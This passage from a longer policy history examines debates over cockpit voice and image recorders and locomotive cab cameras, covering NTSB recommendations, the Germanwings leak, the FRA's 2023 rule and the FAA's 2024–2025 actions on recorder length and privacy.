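Colgan asked ALPA to consider adding voice recordings to its flight operational quality assurance (FOQA) programme, which routinely analyses flight data with the crews' identities removed. The airline wanted to sample recordings from routine flights to see how well pilots followed procedures and the rule on conversation, and it said it would keep the pilots' identities confidential. Sampling might catch lapses that an observer would miss, because pilots probably take more care when somebody is watching. When Colgan observed its pilots after the crash, it found only "minor" breaches of the conversation rule.

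The pilots also had a recent reason to doubt Colgan's assurances. Its non-punitive fatigue policy let them withdraw from a flight if they were too tired. In December 2009, less than a year after the crash, the airline told crews they were abusing the policy and stopped accepting fatigue calls from crew members who had just had time off and not used it properly. Colgan may have been right about the abuse, but the change showed that an employer could narrow a non-punitive policy on its own.

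In its 2010 letter on the accident, the NTSB asked the FAA to make airlines and charter operators "routinely download and analyze all available sources of safety information" as part of FOQA. The recommendation, A-10-29, also called for airlines to remove crews' identities, according to AVweb's *CAPA “Strongly Opposes” Proposed CVR Legislation*.

Cockpit audio is harder to anonymise than flight data because colleagues can recognise a pilot's voice. An airline could give its managers only anonymous transcripts, but somebody would still have to listen to the recording.

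Federal law protected FOQA data because airlines submitted it voluntarily, and the NTSB acknowledged that this protection would lapse under an FAA mandate. It therefore asked the FAA to seek new legal authority to protect the data. Only 19 of the 82 airlines operating under Part 121 had FAA-approved programmes in October 2009, so a voluntary system left most airlines out.

Routine listening might have revealed a habit of chatting at Colgan, but ordinary flight data might have revealed a more specific hazard. The Q400 had a switch that made the stall warning activate at a higher speed, so the warning could come on unexpectedly if the crew's target speeds did not match the switch setting. The NTSB thought such warnings might be more common than anyone realised. FOQA could have counted them without recording conversation, but Colgan's FOQA programme was not yet working when the aircraft crashed.

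### Senate bill S. 3048

On 26 February 2010 Senator Jim DeMint, a South Carolina Republican, introduced S. 3048, the *Pilot Professionalism Assurance Act* (2010), in the U.S. Senate. It would have let airlines use voice and flight data recordings to evaluate individual pilots, send them for a proficiency check, and discipline or dismiss them for endangering passengers. It would have applied despite "any provision in a private contract", overriding the clauses in union agreements that were pilots' main protection against their employers.

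DeMint's bill required airlines to keep the information confidential unless an administrative or judicial proceeding required its disclosure. This would have given pilots some protection from the press but none from their managers. Anyone who disabled a recorder would have faced up to five years in prison, and a commercial pilot would also have lost their job and licence. These penalties could have applied to a protest like the one ALPA briefly threatened in 1989, when it said it would order its members to switch off their voice recorders.

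ALPA replied the same day that monitoring would have a "chilling effect" on conversation in the cockpit and could distract pilots, according to Safety+Health's *Pilots association opposes monitoring of flight recorders*. ALPA also warned that managers might judge remarks out of context and for reasons other than safety. AVweb reported that the Coalition of Airline Pilots Associations, another union group, predicted the bill would destroy the voluntary programmes through which pilots reported their own mistakes.

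Some pilots cited the NTSB's recommendation, A-10-29, to oppose the bill. A sample letter to senators in a pilots' forum post, *demints bill introduced to committee please write your reps in dc*, presented it as evidence that even the NTSB wanted recordings used through FOQA. DeMint's bill had no co-sponsors and died in committee, according to LegiScan's *Bill Sponsors*.

The unions had a good argument against the bill, because pilots who fear dismissal may say less in the cockpit, where they need to question each other's decisions. The argument is weaker against A-10-29, which aimed to find patterns across many flights. But both proposals depended on the same recordings, and once an airline routinely downloaded them, only its rules and the law would stop managers from using them to discipline pilots.

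### The NTSB's case in 2021

At the NTSB's 2004 hearing, the board's own investigator could not think how airlines would use images for routine monitoring. By April 2021, when the board renewed its request for cameras in its list of most wanted safety improvements, it had combined recorders and monitoring in *Install Crash-Resistant Recorders and Establish Flight Data Monitoring Programs*. It argued that recorders and monitoring programmes would help operators prevent crashes "by allowing crew actions to be evaluated regularly".

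The board made this argument after discussing charter and air-tour operators, and did not propose that airlines routinely watch their pilots on video. For airliners, it said images would have helped investigators determine what crews did in recent crashes in Texas, Indonesia and Ethiopia. Runway Girl Network identified these as the crashes of an Atlas Air cargo flight near Houston, two Boeing 737 MAXs, and a Sriwijaya Air 737 in January 2021.

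Airline pilots could still fear that the NTSB's recommendations might lead to routine monitoring of cockpit images. In 2010 the NTSB had asked airlines to analyse "all available sources" of safety information, and it was now asking for cameras on the same aircraft. If the FAA adopted both ideas without an exception for images, airlines would have to include them in that analysis. The NTSB could have reduced this fear by ruling out such use in its request for cameras. In a later request for longer voice recordings, it specified that operators' reviews of safety data should be "nonpunitive", but its 2021 appeal for regular evaluation of crew actions did not include that word.

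### Recommendations A-15-7 and A-15-8

In a letter to the FAA on 22 January 2015, the NTSB closed its two original recommendations for airliner cameras, made in 2000, as "Unacceptable Action/Superseded" and replaced them with A-15-7 and A-15-8. A-15-7 asked the FAA to require image recorders on existing aircraft that already had to carry an FDR and a CVR, and A-15-8 asked for them on new ones.

| Subject | Recommendations of 2000 | Recommendations of 2015 |
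|---|---|---|
| Aircraft covered | Parts 121, 125 and 135 | Parts 121 and 135 |
| Deadline | 2005 for existing aircraft, 2003 for new ones | None |
| What to record | The entire cockpit, including every control position and action | Left to the FAA's technical standard, TSO-C176a, or an equivalent |
| Backup power | 10 minutes | As regulations require for voice recorders |
| Recorder circuit breakers | Out of the crew's reach | Moved to two separate recommendations, A-15-5 and A-15-6 |

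The FAA had objected to the old recommendations, arguing that pilots must be able to cut the power to any electrical system that catches fire. The NTSB answered that crews on advanced aircraft already had no access to some circuit breakers. Separating the breakers from the cameras removed this objection, because the FAA could now reject the NTSB's argument about breakers without also rejecting cameras.

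The board added two crashes to its earlier examples. Air France 447, an Airbus A330, crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, and French investigators had trouble reconstructing what the instruments had shown the pilots. In 2010 a UPS Boeing 747 crashed at Dubai after its cargo caught fire. Investigators could not confirm some instrument readings and switch positions, and the United Arab Emirates' aviation authority said the lack of images had delayed the investigation and its safety recommendations.

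These cases weaken part of ALPA's argument for better flight data, because both aircraft recorded far more parameters than the rules required. But a camera pointed at the instruments could have captured much of the missing information without filming the pilots' faces. After Air France 447, the French investigators asked ICAO only for a recorder that covered the instrument panel, along with rules to keep its images confidential. The NTSB also wanted evidence of what crews did and how well they could see, which would require a wider view.

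ALPA's president, Tim Canoll, called the recommendations "a premature overreaction" that did not fully consider the consequences, according to AIN's *ALPA Quick To Attack NTSB’s Video Recording Idea*. After 15 years of requests, "premature" is hard to defend. The charge of overreaction has more merit, because the letter grew out of a forum on finding lost aircraft, prompted by the disappearance of Malaysia Airlines 370, and cameras would not help searchers find a wreck. Image recorders lost with the wreck would also be no use to investigators.

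Later that year the FAA told the NTSB that it could not safely make cockpit systems tamper-proof and saw "no compelling evidence" for video, according to AVweb's *FAA: Cockpits Can’t Be Made Tamper-Proof*. The recommendations remained open, and in 2023 the FAA gave them to an advisory committee.

### How the Germanwings recording reached the press

On 24 March 2015, two months after the NTSB's letter, Germanwings 9525 crashed in the French Alps on its way from Barcelona to Düsseldorf, killing all 150 people aboard. Searchers found the Airbus A320's voice recorder that day, and it reached the French investigation agency, the BEA, the next day under judicial seal. BEA director Rémi Jouty told reporters that his staff had only just extracted usable sound and had not yet worked out its timing, according to Reuters' *Recording shows pilot locked out of Airbus cockpit before crash* (2015). He gave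 no details of what the recording contained.

The New York Times soon got those details from an unnamed investigator and a senior military official. The investigator said that one pilot had knocked on the cockpit door, got no answer and tried to smash the door down. DW reported that on 26 March the news agency AFP gave a similar account from its own source.

That day French prosecutors publicly accused the co-pilot, Andreas Lubitz, of crashing the plane deliberately. The chief executive of Lufthansa, Germanwings' parent company, told reporters the same thing, citing the voice recording, according to a transcript in The Independent. On 29 March the German newspaper Bild published what it described as a summary of the recording's transcript. The summary included the captain's pleas to open the door and the screams of passengers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Horrifying transcript gives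 timeline of Germanwings plane crash in Alps* (2015).

Bild caused the kind of distress that pilots' unions feared, even though it did not publish the sound. Retelling also introduced errors. The Los Angeles Times reported that the captain had tried for eight minutes to get back into the cockpit. *Newspaper releases summary of transcript of black box recording from Germanwings flight* (Berlinger, 2015) put 13 minutes between one of his pleas and the crash. The 13-minute figure is almost certainly wrong, because the captain left the cockpit at 9:30:24, according to BEA's *D-AIPX Final Report Presentation* (2016), and French controllers had lost radar contact by 9:40.

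The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots' unions across Europe, called the leak a "serious breach" of investigation rules, according to AIN's *Pilot Unions Protest Germanwings Investigation Leaks* (2015). The association also complained that prosecutors had taken the lead from safety investigators before anyone had found the flight data recorder, which searchers recovered on 2 April. The prosecutors were right about the co-pilot, but they had accused him publicly before they could check the cockpit voice recording against the flight data.

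Early disclosure may also have helped to prevent another crash. On 26 March several airlines announced that they would no longer leave a pilot alone in the cockpit. The Lufthansa group followed the next day, although its chief executive had seen no need for the change a day earlier. Passengers benefited from the quick disclosure that a locked-out pilot could not get back in. But the authorities could have told airlines this without anyone leaking a recording or publishing the captain's last words.

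As with the Cali recording, American law did not apply to the Germanwings recording. A ban on leaks would not have covered everything the unions objected to, because the prosecutors spoke openly. Only a rule that kept recordings out of criminal investigations would have stopped them from using it. Few governments would accept such a rule when the evidence suggested that a pilot had killed 149 other people.

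### What investigators learned from the sound

The BEA's final report shows how much investigators can learn from a CVR even when nobody is talking. The microphones picked up one person's breathing throughout the flight. It continued while the captain was speaking and stopped while the co-pilot was eating, so the BEA attributed it to the co-pilot. Investigators could hear it until seven seconds before the crash, which ruled out the possibility that he had died at the controls.

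The flight data also showed that somebody had repeatedly set the selected altitude to 100 feet on the previous flight that day, while the captain was out of the cockpit. The aircraft did not follow the setting because of the way the autopilot was working. Only the co-pilot should have been at the controls, so he was probably rehearsing.

Pilots could argue from this evidence that investigators had solved a deliberate crash without a camera. The sounds of the door and of the captain trying to get back in established who was inside, so the NTSB's usual question of which pilot had moved a control hardly arose. But investigators could argue that the case showed the value of recording the cockpit, since the flight data alone could not have revealed that the captain was locked out.

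Investigators detected more than 100 noises on the cockpit voice recording after the captain left, but could not identify most of them. In May 2015 they flew a similar A320 near Hamburg and recorded the sounds of its switches, seats and door for comparison. They identified the sounds of the pilot's seat, table and armrest, but found that the switch for the cockpit door did not make a consistent noise. A camera could have shown whether and when Lubitz used the switch, and whether he was conscious, which breathing alone does not establish.

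Images would not have explained why the Germanwings co-pilot crashed the aircraft. The most useful evidence about his motives was in his medical records, which most of the experts the BEA consulted thought were consistent with psychotic depression. They could not make a firm diagnosis, partly because his relatives and private doctors refused to be interviewed.

### The unions' campaign at ICAO

Weeks after the Germanwings crash, IFALPA restated its opposition to cockpit cameras. IFALPA claimed, according to AIN, that crews behave "very differently" on camera because they concentrate on avoiding visible mistakes rather than on making decisions and solving problems. It also said that cameras make crews less willing to report incidents, and that images would add nothing significant to investigations.

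IFALPA cited the UK Civil Aviation Authority's simulator study as support for the last claim, but that study found images useful when investigators checked them against other evidence. It did not test whether cameras changed how crews flew.

The unions had more success with ICAO than the NTSB had with the FAA. In 2018, ICAO adopted a standard on flight crew-machine interface recordings. Reynolds, an official of the New Zealand pilots' union, described that year in *High level opposition grows against the use of AIRS* how IFALPA and its member unions had got the word "images" removed from the proposed standard's title. Reynolds said that several governments, the airlines' association IATA and an aerospace manufacturers' association had supported the unions' position.

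Reynolds also claimed the support of the UK's accident investigators, although their former chief, Ken Smart, had argued in favor of cockpit cameras at the NTSB's hearing. Reynolds's account of the outcome was better supported, since the unions had kept ICAO from requiring cameras to show the crew.

In December 2021 IFALPA merged its 2011 and 2016 papers into its current position. Besides the Cali recording, it cited leaks from GOL 1907 (an airliner lost in a mid-air collision over Brazil), Germanwings and Rescue 116 (an Irish coastguard helicopter). IFALPA did not repeat the claims that cameras distract pilots or discourage reporting. It opposed image recorders unless misuse of "recordings and transcripts" could be prevented.

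That condition is hard to meet, although its wording sounds more open to compromise. It covers transcripts as well as audio, so keeping the Germanwings audio private would not have satisfied it. It also applies worldwide, so a single leak could justify continued opposition everywhere unless IFALPA is willing to judge protection country by country.

### The FAA's letter of June 2020

For 15 years the FAA had told the NTSB in letters that it lacked compelling evidence for cameras in airliners. It did not mention the unions' concerns in those letters, according to The Air Current, although one of its officials had raised the protection of images at the 2004 hearing. In June 2020 the FAA's administrator, Steve Dickson, changed the argument in his first letter on the subject, writing that cockpit video recorders "raise significant privacy and security concerns that to date have not been adequately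 addressed". The FAA encouraged voluntary use but did not think a mandate appropriate until those concerns were addressed "more completely".

Once the FAA's objection shifted from usefulness to privacy, the NTSB found it harder to win the argument with evidence. When the FAA was asking for proof that cameras were useful, the board could offer new investigations, such as those into the Talkeetna helicopter and SpaceShipTwo crashes, but no investigation could resolve a privacy objection. Congress could strengthen privacy protection in American law, but the FAA had set no standard for how much protection would be enough.

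The FAA was more willing to record the aircraft's controls than its crew. In March 2020 it said it would consider requiring new aircraft to record displays and switches, Runway Girl Network reported. In April 2021 it told FlightGlobal that its privacy objection stood, and that it was helping with international work to define image recorders that would show displays and the positions of buttons, knobs and switches. Such a recorder would have helped with Air France 447, but probably not with EgyptAir 990.

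## 2008 to 2023: cameras in locomotive cabs

While the FAA was telling the NTSB that cockpit cameras raised unresolved privacy concerns, the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), an agency in the same government department, was preparing to require cameras in the cabs of passenger trains. It published its rule, *Locomotive Image and Audio Recording Devices for Passenger Trains* (2023), in October 2023. Train drivers, known in the United States as engineers, had raised many of the same objections as pilots. Railroads had already been filming them for years when the rule was published, so there is some evidence against which to check the pilots' predictions.

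### Chatsworth and the NTSB's request

On 12 September 2008 a Metrolink commuter train passed a red signal at Chatsworth, near Los Angeles, and hit a Union Pacific freight train head-on. The impact drove the Metrolink locomotive about 52 feet into the first passenger coach, according to the NTSB's *Collision of Metrolink Train 111 with Union Pacific Train LOF65-12*. Twenty-five people died, including the engineer, Robert Sanchez.

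The cab had no camera, but the NTSB concluded that Sanchez missed the signal because he was texting. According to an FRA summary, the messages were about meeting rail enthusiasts that evening. The NTSB also noted weaker signs of inattention. No radio recording captured him calling out the red signal, as he should have done, and the controls he did move were for tasks he had long practised. Metro Magazine reported that on earlier trips he had let unauthorised people ride in the cab and operate the train.

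The Chatsworth accident could be explained without a camera, and the NTSB wanted cameras mainly to enforce the rules. Metrolink already prohibited crews from having a phone switched on in the cab, but the board found that field inspections had failed to enforce such bans. NTSB chairman Deborah Hersman said only constant monitoring would have stopped Sanchez, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NTSB blames engineer for 2008 Metrolink crash*. With cameras, she said, "management cannot turn a blind eye to bad actors".

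In early 2010 the board issued Recommendation R-10-1, which asked the FRA to require crash-protected sound and image recorders, facing both inwards and outwards, in every controlling cab. The board wanted railroads to be able to use the recordings to check that crews were following the rules. In contrast, it had justified cockpit cameras mainly as a tool for investigating accidents, and when it proposed routine monitoring of pilots that same year, it wanted their identities removed. Pilots who suspect that managers will end up using cameras installed for investigators can cite R-10-1 as a precedent.

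### What the courts decided

Metrolink installed inward-facing cameras without waiting for a federal rule. The Brotherhood of Locomotive Engineers and Trainmen, the engineers' union, sued, arguing that the cameras invaded privacy and would not prevent accidents. According to SMART, another rail union, Los Angeles judge Luis Lavin dismissed the case and found no violation of privacy rights.

A 2013 ruling for Kansas City Southern, a freight railroad, matters more for pilots. The railroad wanted two inward-facing cameras in its cabs, and the unions wanted to bargain over them first. Under the Railway Labor Act, a "major" dispute is roughly one about creating new contract terms, and a "minor" one is about what the existing contract allows. In *Kansas City Southern Railway Co. v. Brotherhood of Locomotive Engineers & Trainmen*, U.S. District Judge Elizabeth Foote wrote that she could not decide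 whether the railroad could use the cameras, only how the two sides would settle that question.

The judge ruled that the dispute was minor because the railroad already used stationary surveillance cameras, which gave it an arguable justification under its contracts, according to SMART's *Federal judge sides with KCS on cameras* (2013). Unions may not strike over a minor dispute, so the railroad could install the cameras immediately. The ruling allowed the cameras pending arbitration, according to *Court Allows Use of Inward-Facing Cameras in Freight* by Kaplan Kirsch & Rockwell, a law firm that had represented Metrolink's operator.

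The Railway Labor Act also governs US airlines. An airline might install cameras, citing the voice recorder as its existing practice, and let arbitrators decide later whether it had the right to do so. ALPA contracts that limit the use of recordings would make this harder, but pilots whose contracts lack such a clause would have a weaker case.

The FRA took an even narrower view of privacy. Citing the Supreme Court's 1989 decision in *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association*, it said that crews have no expectation of privacy in a locomotive except in the toilet compartment. This overstates the decision, in which the Court upheld drug and alcohol testing and described railroad workers' expectations of privacy as diminished rather than absent.

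### How Congress broke the deadlock

In 2014 the FRA gave the NTSB's recommendations to an advisory committee, much as the FAA later did with cockpit cameras. The committee never voted on recorder rules or reached a consensus. In the Fixing America's Surface Transportation (FAST) Act of 2015, Congress ordered the FRA to require inward- and outward-facing image recorders in the controlling locomotives of passenger trains, but let the agency decide whether to require sound.

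The FRA proposed a rule in July 2019 and issued the final version four years later. Passenger railroads have until 12 October 2027 to comply, more than 17 years after the NTSB's request. When their trade group, the American Public Transportation Association (APTA), commented on the proposal, it said 76 per cent of passenger locomotives already had image recorders.

The FRA did not show that the cameras were worth their cost, which it estimated at $42 million to $87 million over ten years at a 7 per cent discount rate. It looked for research on how much cameras reduce accidents but could not settle on a figure, so it described the benefits without quantifying them. The FAA had rejected cockpit cameras for lack of compelling evidence, but Congress had ordered the FRA to issue its rule.

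### Why the rule left out freight and sound

Congress had not required cameras in freight locomotives, so the FRA applied its ordinary test of whether the benefits would exceed the costs. It said nobody had shown that they would, and declined to require the cameras. It also argued that a mandate was unnecessary for the largest freight railroads, which expected to have about 20,500 inward-facing cameras "in the near future". The FRA estimated that only 1 per cent of small railroads had inward-facing cameras. It thought small railroads would struggle to afford a mandate and had less need of cameras because their trains were slower and their trips shorter.

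The NTSB called the exclusion of freight railroads "shortsighted", because freight and passenger trains share tracks. The unions opposed a freight mandate, but they wanted the rule's protections for employees to apply wherever a freight railroad chose to install cameras. The FRA refused this request too. It said that it "expected" freight railroads to follow similar practices and that it could reject a railroad's testing programme if managers used cameras to retaliate.

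Freight crews therefore got most of the cameras but the fewest safeguards. Airline pilots could end up in a similar position. The FAA encourages airlines to install cameras voluntarily, and US law leaves airlines largely free to use recordings for discipline. Pilots' unions, by blocking a mandate, may also block the law most likely to limit how airlines use the images.

The rule does not require sound recording either. Airliners have the opposite arrangement, because pilots accepted voice recorders but still resist cameras. Rail unions opposed both cameras and sound recorders. TTD, a federation of transport unions, warned that sound recordings might expose private conversations, and APTA considered them redundant. The FRA concluded that sound would add too little to justify equipment costing $6,000 to $23,349 per locomotive. In the NTSB's *FRA’s Final Rule on Locomotive Recording Devices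 Is Inadequate* (2023), the board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, called the rule a step forward but objected to both omissions.

### What railroads may do with the recordings

The passenger rule gives crews less visual privacy than ICAO's scheme for cockpits. The camera must cover the controls and every place in the cab where a crew member would typically be, and its images must be clear enough to show what people do. It must also work in the dark and record at least five frames a second, although the NTSB wanted ten so that the camera would not miss flashing warning lights.

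| Subject | Passenger railroads | Freight railroads with voluntary cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Routine storage | At least the last 12 hours | No minimum under the rule |
| Storage after a reportable accident | One year, or longer if a federal agency asks | One year, under an older rule |
| Routine checks on crews | Random selection, within 72 hours of the shift | No equivalent requirement, but the FRA "expects" similar practice |
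| Permitted uses | A fixed list | No list |
| Public release by the railroad | Not a permitted use | Not covered |
| Public release by the FRA after an accident it investigates | Transcripts and written descriptions only | The same |

The permitted uses for passenger railroads include investigating accidents, crimes, and violations of federal safety rules or the railroad's own operating rules. BLET wanted the recordings used only for legitimate accident investigations, a limit close to the one pilots' unions demand. The FRA could not have agreed without contradicting the FAST Act, which lets railroads use the recordings to check whether crews follow the rules.

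The Act prohibits railroads from using recordings to retaliate against employees. SMART argued that the ban should also cover punishment for rule violations that managers discover on camera. The FRA disagreed and interpreted retaliation to mean only what other laws already prohibit, such as punishing a whistleblower. A railroad may therefore still discipline an engineer who is recorded using a phone.

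A passenger railroad that uses cab footage to check on crews must select employees at random, by objective criteria, and finish each check within 72 hours of the end of the shift. SMART said this would stop supervisors from tracking employees they dislike, such as union representatives. But the time limit does not apply to investigations of accidents, crimes or violations of federal safety rules. Those rules restrict the use of personal phones, so a supervisor who suspects an engineer of texting can look at older footage if the railroad has kept it.

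The limits on publicity also have gaps. The FRA acknowledged that a court might order a railroad to disclose a recording in a civil lawsuit. It also noted that the NTSB does not stop a recording's owner from releasing the recording after the board publishes its final report on the accident. The FRA's list of permitted uses still applies then, but only to passenger railroads, not freight railroads.

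### How the pilots' predictions compare

Pilots predicted that managers would use cameras for discipline. The rail rule permits this, though how often it happens is less clear. BLET said railroads had historically used operational tests, their routine checks on whether crews follow the rules, to discipline employees indirectly. The FRA expressly declined to address the allegation and offered the random checks as protection against managers who might target someone.

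North County Transit District, which runs the COASTER commuter service near San Diego, told the FRA that it could already watch its cabs live when trains were within range of its wireless network. The FRA does not require live monitoring, and APTA opposed any requirement for it. But the FRA described possible benefits, including letting a railroad intervene if it saw an intruder or a dangerous violation. Pilots who fear that managers will eventually watch them at work can cite North County's system as an example.

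Leaks are harder to assess. BLET warned the FRA that footage might appear on social media under the guise of safety education, but in the FRA's account of the comments on public release, the union cited no leaked recording. This is little evidence of how often leaks happen, because nobody in that exchange offered a count.

BLET also predicted, as IFALPA had for pilots, that crews would put performing for the camera ahead of responding to events. The FRA replied that passenger railroads had long used cameras without any observable harm to safety. When BLET warned that cameras would undermine the FRA's confidential system for reporting near misses, the FRA said that it knew of no evidence of this and that BLET had supplied none. BLET had not proved its case, but neither reply shows that the FRA had measured these effects. The FRA had also been unable to quantify the cameras' benefits.

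The best evidence the FRA offered that cameras improve behaviour came from a 2009 Virginia Tech study of two haulage companies. After the companies installed cameras in their lorries, incidents involving human error fell by 27 per cent at one and 52 per cent at the other. The FRA cautioned that it could not apply these figures directly to railroads and that drivers might return to their old habits. It had also seen footage of an engineer who covered the cameras in his cab, apparently unaware of another one near the back wall. That camera filmed him seemingly playing a game on an electronic device while he drove a freight train. The footage supports BLET's argument that cameras will not stop everyone from using a device, but it also shows that they can catch people who do.

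Pilots had a weaker case when they claimed that images add little to investigations. After an Amtrak train derailed at DuPont, Washington, in December 2017, cab video and sound helped the NTSB rule out both phone use and a brief conversation between the engineer and conductor as causes. The FRA noted that this was only one accident, and the NTSB had relied on sound as well as pictures.

Like ALPA, rail unions also argued that the money would do more good if spent on prevention. Their strong example was positive train control, which automatically stops a train before it can pass a red signal. The NTSB (2010) said it would have prevented the Chatsworth collision, and the FRA did not dispute that it could have prevented many, if not all, of the accidents cited in support of the camera rule. Congress required both train control and cameras anyway. The FRA reasoned that train control can prevent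 some accidents but cannot give investigators a full account of what the crew did before the accidents it doesn't prevent.

### Why trains are an imperfect comparison

A commuter engineer often works alone in the cab, as Sanchez did, so investigators seldom have to ask who moved the throttle when the event recorder shows that it moved. They more often ask about attention, such as whether the engineer was looking at a phone. The rail cases therefore do little to test the NTSB's argument that it needs to know which of two pilots moved a control.

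Engineers also had no earlier promise about cab recordings to defend, whereas pilots believe they received one with the voice recorder. Rail unions distrusted managers for other reasons. Congress also required the cameras and limited their use in the same law, so crews did not have to accept cameras and hope that limits would follow.

Finally, few American passenger trains leave the country. The FRA compared its rule with the locomotive recorder standards Canada issued in 2020 and found no conflict that concerned it. Canadian passenger trains that enter the United States must follow the American rule. Airline pilots fly to many more countries, and the broadcast of the Cali recording and the Germanwings leaks both followed crashes abroad. The rail rule doesn't show whether an American law could protect cockpit images held by a foreign court or investigator.

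## 2023 to 2026: Congress and an FAA committee decline to require cameras

Congress settled the argument over train cameras by ordering the railway regulator to write a rule. In June 2023 the House of Representatives began considering a bill that would have done much the same for airliners, but a month later the bill no longer included the camera provision.

### How the video requirement disappeared

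H.R. 3935 was the House's version of the law that periodically renews the FAA's powers. According to The Air Current, section 525 of the original text would have required airlines to equip every Part 121 aircraft with a voice recorder and a "cockpit video recorder", each able to hold at least 25 hours. In 2000 the NTSB had asked for only two hours of images. Airliners usually make several flights a day, so after an accident, 25 hours of video would often have shown several crews, most of whom were not involved.

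The version that reached the House in July kept the requirement for longer voice recordings but dropped the one for video. The dates of the change are documented, but not who asked for it. The Air Current counts it among the pilots' unions' successes in blocking cameras, though it names no member of Congress, amendment or union letter. The claim is plausible because the unions had opposed cameras for more than two decades, but airlines also had a reason to object, since they would have paid for the equipment.

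### What the 2024 Act kept

The FAA Reauthorization Act became law on 16 May 2024. Section 366 requires 25-hour voice recorders on airliners built from 16 May 2025 and gives airlines until May 2030 to fit them to older aircraft.

The NTSB had asked for longer recordings in 2018, after an Air Canada Airbus A320 nearly landed on a taxiway at San Francisco in July 2017. It descended to 100 feet and flew over two other aircraft before climbing away. By the time airline officials learned how serious the incident was, the CVR had recorded over the approach. In January 2024 the NTSB said that overwritten recordings had hampered at least 14 more investigations since its request.

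The Act also required the FAA to restrict the use of voice recordings. According to The Air Current, only federal agencies and foreign accident investigators may use them, and only to investigate accidents, incidents or crimes. Neither the FAA nor an airline may use them to discipline crew members, according to a summary in an FAA committee's working papers. US law had previously left airlines largely free to do so. But the Act expressly allows criminal investigators to use the recordings, which the unions' version of purpose limitation would forbid.

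These limits apply to voice recordings. Congress had little reason to write similar limits for cockpit images after it dropped the video requirement, so an airline that installs cameras voluntarily may face fewer restrictions on the images than on the sound.

### The 25-hour rule and the privacy comments

The FAA (2026) issued its own 25-hour rule on 2 February 2026. It went beyond what Congress had required by including new private and charter aircraft that existing rules require to carry a CVR. Those with 29 or fewer seats have until February 2027 if they weigh at least 27,000 kg, and until February 2029 if they are lighter. The FAA left the refitting of older airliners to the Act.

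Of the 114 comments on the proposal, 37 discussed privacy. Five pilots' unions, including ALPA, feared people would misuse the additional recordings. The Teamsters union and four individuals thought pilots might censor themselves in the cockpit. Three people pointed out that a 25-hour recording would expose crews to scrutiny over earlier flights unrelated to the accident.

The FAA replied that its regulations already bar it from using CVR recordings to fine pilots or act against their licences, and that it knew of no report that it had misused a recording. It said that what an owner does with the data after the FAA returns a recorder is "outside FAA's jurisdiction and beyond FAA's regulatory reach", and that commenters should take those concerns to the airlines. This position is hard to reconcile with section 366, in which Congress had told the FAA to protect the recordings. The FAA's reply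 on privacy did not mention that instruction.

The FAA needed much less evidence for longer voice recordings than for cameras. It estimated that the rule would cost $69.7 million over 20 years but did not quantify the benefits, because it could not predict which future safety improvements would come from a CVR. It had rejected cameras for years for lack of compelling evidence, and then because of unresolved privacy concerns. For longer voice recordings, it decided that investigators' needs outweighed the privacy concerns about recordings that the FAA itself held.

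One reason for the difference is that a 25-hour recorder adds at most about $5,200 to the price of a new aircraft. Another is that pilots already had a CVR in the cockpit. Congress had also required the FAA to mandate the longer recorders on airliners. But the FAA chose to include the smaller aircraft, even though the benefit had not been quantified.

### The committee and its vote

Meanwhile, the FAA had asked its Investigative Technologies committee to consider the NTSB's requests for cameras in airliners (A-15-7 and A-15-8) and in smaller aircraft. The committee's charter, which set this task, took effect on 7 June 2023, the same month that H.R. 3935 was introduced. The committee met in private and could only advise.

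The committee's co-chairs were Charisse Green of the FAA, Robert Ireland of Airlines for America and Jeff Mee of ALPA. Another pilots' union group, the Coalition of Airline Pilots Associations (CAPA), also had a vote, as did Boeing, Airbus and trade groups for airlines, equipment makers and private owners. The NTSB sent an observer.

In its January 2025 interim report, the committee planned to ask the FAA to address privacy and misuse before requiring cameras. It then opposed a requirement in the FAA's *Investigative Technologies Aviation Rulemaking Committee Final Report* (2025), completed on 29 August. Eleven organisations agreed with the report as written. ALPA, CAPA and the Regional Airline Association agreed with comments or exceptions, and none voted against it. Each organisation voted on the whole report, which also covered subjects such as underwater beacons and flight tracking, so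 the result does not measure support for the advice on cameras.

### What it advised for airliners

The committee made four recommendations on cockpit image recorders:

- HRT5.a opposes an FAA requirement for Class C image recorders in Part 121 or Part 135 operations.
- HRT5.b asks the FAA to protect crews' privacy and prevent misuse of images in any rule or policy that could lead to cameras.
- HRT5.c asks the FAA to consider the installation problems and other concerns in CAP 762, the British simulator study, before requiring cameras.
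- HRT5.d asks the NTSB to work with unions, manufacturers and the FAA on best practices for reviewing images.

The wording of HRT5.a is odd because pilots object mainly to Class A recorders, which show the crew, not Class C recorders, which film the instruments. The committee was also declining to adopt an ICAO standard that offers Class C recorders only as one of three options for small turbine aeroplanes.

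The committee answered the NTSB's broader request in its explanation of HRT5.b. It recognised that images help investigators when they supplement other evidence, but said that legal protection and technology were not good enough for it to recommend cameras "at this time". Its position was more moderate than ALPA's. The union told The Air Current in July 2025, a month before the committee finished, that cockpit cameras "will not improve safety".

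The committee favoured recording screens and switches, as ICAO already requires on some new aircraft types, over using cameras. It also wanted new types to record more flight data, such as finer measurements of the flight controls. Neither would necessarily show which pilot had operated a shared switch.

### The case about misuse

The committee relied mainly on the history of leaked voice recordings, but chose its examples carelessly. It listed "Delta 1187", apparently meaning Delta 1141, whose tape became public through a court order, not a leak. It also said audio from Germanwings 9525 had leaked, although the press is known to have obtained only accounts of it. The broadcast of the American 965 tape is a much better example.

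A working paper on privacy in appendix B10 cites a 2010 book that counted 57 prosecutions of aviation professionals worldwide since 1956, or about one a year. The count includes air traffic controllers, mechanics and managers as well as pilots. It shows that pilots have some reason to fear prosecution after an accident. But the paper does not report how many cases depended on cockpit recordings, so the count does not show how much a camera would add to the risk.

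The same paper claims that the Supreme Court's 1965 decision in *Griswold v. Connecticut* gave Americans a right to privacy in all their affairs, including at work. That case was about married couples' use of contraceptives, and the Court decided nothing about workplaces.

The committee's best argument was that American airliners fly to countries where the FAA cannot protect a recording. But if the FAA has to solve that problem first, it may never be able to require cameras. According to the working paper on cameras in appendix B5, airline pilots' unions would oppose new investigative technologies until "enhanced global regulations" prevented misuse. The committee did not say which countries would have to change their laws, or whether better protection in the United States would be enough for aircraft that only fly domestic routes.

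### The case about cost

The committee did not estimate the cost of cameras. It said that a cockpit might need five or six, that each aircraft type would need its own installation, and that nobody was making a recorder certified to the FAA's standard, TSO-C176a.

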